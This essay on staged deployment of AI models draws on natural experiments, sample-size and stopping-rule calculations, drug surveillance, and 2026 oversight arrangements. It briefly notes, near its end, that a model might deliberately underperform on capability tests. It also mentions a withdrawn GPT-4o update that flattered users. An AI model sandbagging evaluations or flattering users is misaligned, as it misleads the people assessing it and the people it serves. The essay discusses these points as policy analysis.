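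The paper appeared in November 2022, almost 19 years after Facebook opened at Harvard. The staggered introduction had made the effect measurable, but nobody had arranged to measure it. The health survey served other purposes and had no questions about social media. For 675 of the colleges, the researchers had to infer the introduction dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page. The survey's organisers rewrote it after spring 2008, which made later answers hard to compare with earlier ones. If they had done so in 2005, the study might have been impossible. All the survey answers the study needed had been collected by 2008, so a team that had planned it in advance could have reported more than a decade sooner.

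By 2022 the product had also changed. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on the study, notes that the early site had no content feed and no general photo sharing. The US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people's mental health nevertheless cites the study.

### Stages without a comparison group

AI developers have also released models in stages, mostly to look for misuse or to test safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes during 2019. The smallest came out in February and the largest, about twelve times its size, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. The company wanted to see how people used each version before releasing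 the next, and to give researchers and the public time to prepare.

OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but almost no evidence that they had the skill or plans to carry it out. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Meanwhile, programmers had built tools for completing code and correcting grammar. Outside partners studied specific risks, and researchers at Cornell University found that each increase in model size did less to make the text harder for people to detect. These findings helped OpenAI decide to release the largest version.

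Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring revealed much more about amateurs than about governments and skilled criminals, who don't plan in public forums. They also foresaw that an easy-to-use service for producing text at scale could enable misuse by unskilled people, but could not say when one would appear.

GPT-2's staged release could not have supported a study like the one on Facebook, because each version became available to everyone at once. If fake news had increased in May 2019, nobody could have compared places that had the new version with places that didn't. Each stage was also a test of a weaker model than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release.

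People other than the developer can also end a release stage early. Students built and published a model similar to GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer first offered controlled access. The same paper notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

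In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the US government's request. On June 26 it gave the model to around 20 government-approved companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026) dates the public release to July 9. The White House disputes that OpenAI needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

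OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the preview would test whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. A preview with 20 companies can answer those questions within days, but the announcement did not name any societal effect to measure. The preview would have been a poor test of effects on employment, because the companies were not a random sample and an effect on hiring would have had to be very large to show up among 20 of them in 13 days.

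Choosing the early users differently could make a partial release more informative. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access. This could reveal a wider range of uses, and outside auditors would not have to fear losing access for criticising the developer. A board could also select suitable applicants by lottery and collect the same data from those not selected, for comparison.

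### Learning from interruptions

Governments have accidentally created comparison groups by cutting off access to a model. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. They used the public activity of more than 36,000 people on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, over four working days before the ban began and four after.

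Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Among those with newer accounts, whom the researchers treated as less experienced, the chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they couldn't recognise, or had distracted them. More experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems.

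These results cover a very short period and an incomplete ban. Italians' searches for ways around the block jumped, and other AI coding tools remained available. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that there were no reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT. A small average effect could therefore hide a large one among people who relied on it. But that version could appear in the same month as the ban because GitHub's records are public and updated daily, and researchers have no comparable record of loneliness or trust.

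A similar opportunity arose in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Access returned on July 1, the day Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the restrictions.

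*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether a better benchmark score leads to more finished work. Most Fable 5 users switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which scores 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software tasks. The study followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. It measured the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week.

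Access to Fable 5 raised that share by only 1.4 percentage points (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua suggests that programmers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older model can already do. In a separate analysis of five ordinary upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2), but those programmers chose when to switch.

The measure left little room for improvement because 93% of the Fable 5 users' changes had already succeeded before the model's release. The interval for Fable 5 allows a gain of 4.3 points, which would have eliminated more than half of the failures. In a sample of the changes, 95% of those who accepted a change had also proposed it, so acceptance was a weak test of quality. The share accepted within an hour started at about 74% and did not change either, but its interval ran from −5.8 to 5.8 points. The study is good evidence against treating an 11-point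 benchmark lead as a large gain in accepted code, but much weaker evidence about the time programmers saved or the value of what they built.

The study appeared in November, after Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Five months is much shorter than 19 years, but it was long enough for newer models to replace the ones the study compared.

### Withdrawal has costs of its own

Removing a model does not undo all its effects on users. When OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, the backlash was so strong that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). In April, OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o within days of its release, but by August many people had built habits around the model itself.

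*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts about the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Other posts came from people who had built GPT-4o into their work and lost it without notice, or who resented losing the choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the protest, found that one theme was how OpenAI had handled the transition, including the notice it gave and whether a replacement was ready. People who write protest posts are not typical users, so these studies show what kinds of harm occurred but not how common they were.

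*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If so, a harm such as dependence would make losing the model most painful for the users with the most reason to stop using it.

Distress at losing a model can also distort studies that rely on interruptions. Suppose a user's loneliness score is 5 before they try a companion chatbot, 4 while they use it, 6 in the month after they lose it, and 5 again later. Comparing the month before the withdrawal with the month after suggests that the chatbot reduces loneliness by 2 points, which is twice its true effect.

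### When one person's use affects another's outcome

Interference, which occurs when one person's use changes other people's outcomes, can give a trial the wrong answer even if the developer assigns access at random. Suppose that using an AI model to write job applications raises an applicant's chance of an interview by 5 percentage points. If everyone uses it, though, recruiters can no longer tell applicants apart by their letters and fill more posts through personal contacts, which lowers everyone's chance by 8 points. Let u be 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and let s be the share of applicants who use the model. If the harm grows in proportion to s, the change in a person's chance, in percentage points, is

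$$5u-8s$$

The table shows what happens as use spreads:

| Share using the model | Change for users | Change for non-users | Users minus non-users | Average change for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.92 | −0.08 | +5 | −0.03 |
| 50% | +1 | −4 | +5 | −1.5 |
| 100% | −3 | (none left) | (none left) | −3 |

A trial that gives 1% of applicants access and compares them with the rest measures a gain of 5 points, but full adoption causes a loss of 3. Giving half of the applicants access still doesn't reveal the loss, because the harm falls equally on both groups and cancels out in the comparison. The 5-point gain is what each applicant gets from using the model, given what others do, so everyone has a reason to adopt it even though they all end up worse off.

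Interference can also make a trial underestimate a model's benefits. If programmers use a model to find flaws in software that everyone shares, non-users benefit too, so comparing them with users understates the total gain.

Facebook's introduction avoided part of this problem because almost everyone at a college could join at the same time, and about 85% of students did. The estimated effect therefore includes harm to students who never joined, such as missing out on invitations. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to stop using Facebook leave out most such effects. Yet when Braghieri and colleagues compared their result for severe depression with a similar measure from one of those experiments, the effects were close in size (0.07 and 0.09 standard deviations). This hints that most of the harm came from people's own use, although the two studies covered different people and periods.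 Assessors need to measure interference in each case, because it can be small even where it could in theory be large.

### Releasing to whole communities

A developer can capture more of the interference by giving access to whole towns, schools or firms and comparing them with others that are still waiting. In the job example, suppose that 6 of the 8 points of harm come from applicants and recruiters in the same town and 2 from national employers. If everyone in one small town gets the model, each applicant gains 5 points and loses 6, ending up 1 point worse off than applicants in a town without access. This estimate is still too favourable, because full adoption would leave applicants 3 points worse off, but it correctly shows a harm where the individual trial showed a benefit.

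The right kind of group depends on where people affect each other. If the developer had released the model school by school, and only 3 of the 8 points came from competition between leavers of the same school, the comparison would have given +2. Schools would be a better choice for studying homework, and firms for studying how colleagues divide their work.

Giving different towns different levels of access can separate a model's direct benefit to users from its effect on non-users. For example, if a random half of applicants in one town have the model, users might gain 2 points while non-users lose 3. The 5-point difference between the groups is the direct benefit. Measuring the 3-point loss requires comparing the non-users with applicants in a town where nobody has access, so a trial within one town would miss it.

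Releasing by group makes estimates less precise, because people in the same place share an economy, schools and local news. With N people in groups of m, and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of two people in the same group, a study is about as informative as one with this many independent people:

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 100 towns each have 1,000 applicants and the correlation between outcomes within a town is 0.05, the 100,000 applicants provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Adding towns therefore helps much more than adding applicants in each town.

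The waiting towns must also be free of the model's influence. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) illustrates this with a study of police guards on certain city blocks. Car theft fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks and did not change appreciably one or two blocks away. If the thieves had moved next door, comparing guarded blocks with their neighbours would have exaggerated the benefit. Similarly, if applicants commute, researchers should compare the towns that have the model with distant towns as well as nearby ones.

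Boundaries are harder to enforce for a chatbot than for police guards. Facebook could limit access by checking college email addresses, but many Italians tried to get around the ChatGPT ban. A developer can control access most easily when it sells a model to an employer for the whole staff.

Even if a town-by-town release is perfectly enforced, comparing towns misses effects that reach the whole country. In the job example, if half of all towns have access, national employers' response sets applicants back by about 1 point in every town, so the comparison doesn't show it. The same is true of effects on wages that employers set nationally and on voters' trust in what they read online. Researchers could instead compare countries that adopt a model at different times, but there are few such countries and they differ in many other ways.

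Slow changes are also easy to miss, because the comparison ends once the last group gets access. Most American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so methods that used colleges still without it as a comparison could follow the effect for only about two semesters. If recruiters took three years to change how they hire, but the last towns got the model after six months, most of the harm would occur after there were no towns without the model left to compare.

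## How to stage deployment and monitor it when forecasts are weak

A developer that releases a model in steps often has to decide when to take the next step before the slow effects of the last one have appeared. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reviews the work of the British researcher David Collingridge, who described this problem for technology in general in 1980. When a technology is new, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But, as Collingridge put it, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In one example, engineers in 1908 could still have changed the car's design with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

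To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct, and keeping alternatives available in the meantime. The cost of correcting a mistake, which Collingridge called its control cost, is higher for large installations with long lead times. Competition also makes correction harder, because companies racing to improve one design stop exploring others.

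A developer can switch off a frontier model within minutes, but institutions that have adapted to the model can't change back so quickly. A clinic that dismissed its counsellors because patients were using a chatbot would need months to replace them.

Parson (2016) argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the dilemma is less severe for some technologies than for others. Regulators have controlled many pollutants fairly well because scientists understood how the pollutants cause harm, even when the factories that emitted them were new. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but few organisations run them, and engineers have built in several layers of protection. Control has been hardest where the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or where one name covers many different technologies. Parson puts AI in the last group.

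Some misuse of AI resembles the pollutants, because experts already know the steps in making a dangerous pathogen. But most societal effects depend on how people respond, so a developer can learn about them only once people start using the model. Parson recommends adopting controls before the evidence is complete, as long as regulators can later tighten or loosen them. A staged release can apply the same idea to a single model.

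### Forecasts on record before release

Before anyone uses a new AI assistant that its developer expects to reach 100 million people, assessors should record their forecasts in a form that others can check. For example, they might give an 80% chance that, six months after the assistant reaches 300,000 people, between 1% and 3% of them will use it for more than two hours a day. They should include a baseline, such as the figure for the previous model, and give an outside body a copy so that nobody can revise the forecast later. They need separate forecasts for each release plan the developer is considering.

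Assessors need time to learn whether such forecasts are reliable. With 20 forecasts per release and four releases a year, they would have 80 to score after a year. If their 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 64 of the outcomes should fall inside them, give or take 4. A count of 48 would be strong evidence of overconfidence, but the evidence would be weaker if a single event, such as a rival's launch, caused many of the misses.

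Even a very uncertain forecast can help set the size of the first stage. If assessors can say only that between 0.1% and 10% of users will become dependent on the assistant, a full release to 100 million users could make from 100,000 to 10 million people dependent. That range is a good reason to start with a few thousand users.

### Stages of reach and power

Developers often define stages by the number of users, but what a model may do without human approval matters too. An assistant that only answers questions affects the world through its users' decisions, while one that can send emails or spend money can do damage before anyone has read its output. If a developer expands either the number of users or the model's permissions at each stage, but never both, it will have a better idea of the likely cause when something goes wrong.

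The table shows a possible sequence, and how much harm could remain hidden if nobody came to serious harm in a stage:

| Stage | People | What the assistant may do | Highest plausible rate of harm after no cases | Cases at that rate among 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | Answer questions | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | Answer questions | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | Act, with approval for each step | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
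| 4 | 10 million | Act, with approval for each step | 3 in 10 million | 30 |
| 5 | 10 million | Act alone, within limits the user sets | 3 in 10 million | 30 |

The rates come from a simple calculation. If each person has a risk p, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a harm affects each person with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A rate of 3 in 10,000 is therefore still just plausible after no cases among 10,000 people, and at that rate 30,000 people would come to harm in a population of 100 million.

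The calculation assumes that the developer would notice every case and that later users will resemble the early ones. If the developer noticed only one case in ten, the true rate could be ten times higher, which would turn the 30,000 cases into 300,000. A first stage made up of software engineers would provide little evidence about lonely teenagers. A good result at one level of power also doesn't carry over to the next, so stage 3 starts again with 300,000 people.

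### Indicators and their delays

The developer also has to decide what to watch. Each link between a model and a society needs its own indicator, and the later links take longer to show a change. For an assistant that people use for emotional support, the indicators might be as follows, with delays that are only rough guesses:

| Link | Indicator | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Model to output | Share of sampled replies that encourage a harmful plan | Days |
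| Output to use | Share of people who use the assistant for emotional support, and for how long | Weeks |
| Use to effect on a person | Loneliness and time with friends, compared with people who don't have the assistant | Months |
| People to institutions | Counselling hours that clinics offer | A year or more |
| Institutions to society | National rates of depression | Several years |

Delay is dangerous when use is growing fast. If the number of users doubles every D months and a harm takes L months to show, the number of people exposed by then has grown by a factor of

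$$2^{L/D}$$

If the number of people who have used an assistant doubles every month and its harms take six months to appear, that number grows 64-fold before the first cases appear. Suppose the assistant starts with 10,000 users and harms 1% of people six months after they begin. When the first 100 cases appear, 640,000 people have already used it. If stopping doesn't help those who have already started, another 6,300 will be harmed even if the developer withdraws the assistant that day.

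Holding the release at 10,000 people for six months would limit the harm to about 100 cases. But it would also deny everyone else the benefits, and the model might be out of date before the stage ended, as Fable 5 was within five months. A developer therefore can't wait to see the slow effects of every model. It can instead follow the same people across versions to measure the combined effect of a series of models, though not the contribution of each.

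Early signs can also shorten the delay. Dai and colleagues found in 2026 that discussion of emotional dependence had risen sharply in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT nearly six months before major news outlets reported the problem. If the number of users doubles every month, acting six months earlier means acting when there are 1/64 as many users. But an early sign is useful only if it is correlated with the later harm. Users' approval of the GPT-4o update was measured early, in its trial, but it was not a sign of the harm that followed.

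### How many people a comparison needs

The simplest way to form a comparison group is to choose some people at random and keep them on the old model. Let p₁ be the share of people with a problem in one group and p₂ the share in the other. The number of people needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise in depression from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 people per group. Among 100 million users, that rise would mean 100,000 more people with depression. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 people per group.

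Only a small share of users needs to get the old model. If 10 million people have the assistant, a comparison group of about 78,000 is enough to detect the rise from 1% to 1.1%, because the group with the new model is so large that it adds almost no random error.

The developer must also find out how people are doing, which their messages may not reveal. If only one person in ten answers a survey, the developer has to invite about 1.6 million people per group to get 163,000 answers. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Lonely users, for example, might be more or less likely to reply. Where one person's use affects others, the developer should withhold the release from whole towns, which further increases the number of people needed. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of only 0.001 between the outcomes of two people in the same town, each group needs about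 326 towns instead of 163.

In an early stage with 10,000 people, the developer can look for common and fairly large effects, but it has no realistic chance of detecting a small rise in a rare problem. It should say so before the stage begins, because otherwise it may treat finding no such rise as permission to continue.

### Stopping rules

Before each stage the developer should fix the results that would make it halt, narrow or reverse the release. Suppose it will tolerate one serious case per 100,000 people. In a stage of 300,000 people, that means three expected cases, but chance alone could easily produce five. The developer has to choose how many cases should trigger a halt:

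| True rate | Expected cases | Chance of a halt at 5 cases | Chance of a halt at 7 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (tolerable) | 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 2 in 100,000 | 6 | 71% | 39% |
| 4 in 100,000 | 12 | 99% | 95% |

Halting at seven cases avoids most false alarms but usually misses a doubling of the tolerable rate. Halting at five catches most doublings but also stops almost one in five harmless releases. The choice depends on how serious the harm is and how disruptive a pause would be, and the developer should make it before a launch date can influence the decision. The total number of cases can only rise, so checking it daily doesn't change these odds.

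Repeatedly testing an indicator that goes up and down makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests for a difference between two groups ten times during a stage and halts at the first p-value below the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Watching many indicators also raises the chance. With 20 independent indicators and no real harm, the chance that at least one crosses its 5% threshold is 64%. The developer can set a stricter threshold for each test, or treat the first alarm as a reason to pause and collect new data.

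The rule should also cover missing evidence. If a survey comes late, the stage should last longer. A developer that moves to the next stage anyway gives its staff a reason to neglect the survey.

### A way back that someone has tried

A stopping rule does little good if the developer can't carry it out. Even a company with full control of a model may be unable to restrict it precisely, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Before widening a release, a developer could practise removing one function, such as the ability to spend money, or blocking access in one region.

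The developer could also return a random 1% of users to the previous model for a week and record what goes wrong. Some programs may fail, and some people may be distressed, as many were when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Finding this out with 3,000 users is better than finding it out with 10 million. Keeping the previous model running would cost money, but it follows Collingridge's advice to keep alternatives available.

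Institutions also need to be able to return to working without the model. A hospital that joins an early stage could agree that, until the stage ends, it will keep enough trained staff to work without the assistant. This makes the trial more expensive and hides some of the effects on employment, since the hospital isn't free to cut jobs. For effects like these, the developer has to choose between observing how institutions fully respond and being able to reverse that response.

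### What drug surveillance adds

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. They usually approve a medicine after trials on a few thousand people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 may appear only after approval. Doctors and patients then report suspected side effects. These reports work well for detecting harms that are rare and distinctive. In 1961 doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severely shortened limbs in newborns because the condition was otherwise so unusual.

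Relying on doctors to notice a drug's side effects works badly when the side effect is a common illness. Tens of millions of people took the painkiller Vioxx after its approval in 1999, and a doctor whose older patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect the drug. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, another painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, argued that naproxen was protecting people's hearts, and the trial couldn't test that explanation because it had no placebo group.

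In 2004, a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel found that heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common with Vioxx as with a placebo. The trial had about 2,600 participants, and the difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug after these results.

Incident reports about AI have the same strengths and weaknesses. They can show that an agent emptied someone's bank account, but not that a chatbot slightly raised the rate of depression. A long-term comparison of a few thousand people may be more informative about such small effects than reports from millions.

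AI is harder to monitor than a drug in several ways. A pill contains the same substance from one year to the next, whereas developers update their models often. Health systems record who took a drug and who fell ill, but an AI company rarely knows whether its users have lost their jobs. Researchers could recruit volunteers to link their accounts to health or employment records, although these volunteers may not be typical users.

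### What exists in 2026

Monitoring of AI after release is largely voluntary and fragmented, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI publish summaries of how people use their models, which can reveal a new use within weeks. But the companies disclose little overall, and their records don't show what happens after a user closes the window. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, gather reports of harm, but contributing is voluntary and the two are not coordinated. Ziosi and colleagues describe linking data on where models are in use, how people use them and what happens next as an unsolved problem.

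The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to explain why they consider a model safe enough to release. It also requires them to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak tests and for abilities that emerge after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out. If nobody was harmed in a trial of 10,000 people, a simple margin would be to plan for a harm rate of 3 in 10,000.

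Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. A US executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework under which the federal government can access leading models for up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare argues that this framework has become a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge what the tests cover. Whatever they cover, tests before release can't reveal effects that depend on ordinary people using the model.

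Outside assessors have also begun to work inside the companies. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in a few narrow categories. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

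Embedded assessors could check whether a company recorded its forecasts and followed its own stopping rules. They might also have drawn attention to the doubts about the GPT-4o update that testers raised and OpenAI overrode. But they can learn about effects on people's lives only if someone measures those effects.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September for slowing development itself so that risk prevention can keep up with capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws in November that would include a limit on how quickly developers can use AI to improve AI. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, according to a newsletter by Parekh (2026).

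This wait applies to a company's own use of a model, so its main benefit would be more time to notice misbehaviour before the model influences its successor. If the public could use the model during those 60 to 90 days, the developer would also learn about early use. But if the number of users doubled every month, it would grow four- to eightfold in that time, and a harm that takes six months to appear would not yet be visible.

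| Arrangement | Could catch | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, up to 30 days before release | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Anything that depends on ordinary use |
| Embedded assessors | Misbehaving models, broken company rules | Effects on people that nobody measures |
| Developers' usage studies | New uses, signs of distress in messages | Harm that messages don't reveal |
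| Incident reports | Rare and distinctive harms | Small rises in common problems |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | Misbehaviour in early use | Harms that take longer to appear |

None of these arrangements measures slow effects on people's lives against a comparison group. Anthropic's other proposals wouldn't either. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would have developers report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. A national statistics office may be better placed to measure slow effects because it already holds records of employment and sometimes of health. If a developer chose at random which towns or firms received a model first, the office could compare them with those still waiting.

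Someone must also have the power to enforce a stopping rule. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. The objection also applies to a staged release, because the company that defines the stages profits from finishing them early. If outside assessors publish their findings, it is harder for the company to ignore a rule quietly, but it can still release the model. Amodei accepts that governments need more power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports his view that the June order should have made testing mandatory.

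### Resilience instead of prediction

If nobody can forecast AI's effects well, preparing society for many possible effects may be better than managing each release. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to prioritize resilience and avoid restricting access to AI, because they think restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and make society more fragile.

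*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to prepare for harmful uses of AI. Society can make a harmful use harder, make it less likely to succeed, or reduce the damage afterwards. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords, the company can keep staff contact details private, train staff to recognise such emails, and plant false documents on its servers to mislead a thief.

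The main reason given for these defences is that control over models weakens as models become cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. A careful developer that delays its own release can't stop competitors from releasing theirs.

This is a strong argument for resilience, and some forms of resilience hardly need forecasts. Unemployment pay helps people who lose their jobs whether the cause is AI or a recession. But other defences depend on knowing what is coming. A government needs some idea of which jobs will disappear before it can retrain workers for new ones, and schools need time to redesign their exams. Bernardi and colleagues note that adaptation usually takes deliberate planning. In one of their examples, speed limits and public campaigns helped to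 reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but only after many people had died.

Staged release and resilience help each other, because the early stages show which defences society needs and a slower rollout gives it time to build them. Staging by one company will achieve less if a rival releases a similar model to everyone, which is a reason to apply the same rules to all frontier developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines both approaches, setting out duties for developers alongside public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks.

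### Thresholds, and harms with no second stage

Staged release is also unsuitable for some harms, because it relies on the developer surviving its mistakes and learning from them. If each release has a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one of 20 releases does so is about 2%. Monitoring wouldn't help, because the first case it detected would be the pandemic itself. For such harms, the developer has to judge before the first stage whether the model has the dangerous ability, and hold it back if it does or if the safeguards are too weak.

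Capability thresholds can be used to stage deployment, but Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that companies trust them too much. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because better prompts or further training might bring the ability out, and a model might deliberately do badly. The five company frameworks they reviewed, from 2023 to 2025, also left out unforeseen dangers and never stated how much risk was acceptable. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including the unknown part, and stop when it exceeds the expected benefits.

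A developer can partly answer this objection by leaving a safety margin, for instance by holding back a model that comes close to a threshold, and by testing versions trained to be as dangerous as possible. A numerical estimate of the unknown dangers would be largely guesswork, but stating it would let others challenge it. Small first stages help with unexpected harms that are limited and appear quickly, but they do nothing about an unexpected catastrophe, so the objection still holds for that case.

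Models with downloadable weights raise a similar problem, because the developer can't narrow or reverse the release once the weights are public. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. Weights can become public even after a limited release. Bernardi and colleagues mention that the weights of Meta's Llama leaked a week after the company began sharing them with researchers.

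A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first run the model on its own servers and monitor its use for several months. This would show how ordinary people use the model but reveal less about criminals, who would wait for the version without safeguards. The developer should therefore also test what the model can do with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights.

Downloadable models trail closed ones by an estimated three to 12 months, so monitoring a closed model could show governments what a downloadable one will soon make possible. Three months is too short for most slow effects to appear, but 12 would be enough to detect some of them if someone had set up the comparison at the start.

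### What assessment before release is still for

When a developer releases a model in stages, its assessors have to decide before deployment whether any release is safe enough to begin, which means testing for abilities that could cause irreversible harm. They no longer have to predict how many people will be lonely or unemployed in three years. They can also measure the model's outputs with some precision, including how teams of agents behave, and repeat the tests each time the model is given more power to act.

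Assessors would also use their forecasts, however uncertain, to choose the indicators and the size of the first stage, and to estimate how long each stage must last. They would calculate the smallest effect detectable at each stage and tell the developer which effects would go undetected.

Some measurements can only be made before a release. To find out whether an assistant makes people lonelier, researchers need to know how lonely they were without it, and people's later memories are a poor substitute. Researchers studying Facebook could use a suitable survey that happened to exist already. Assessors of a new model can start one before release, both in the places that will get the model first and in those that will get it last.
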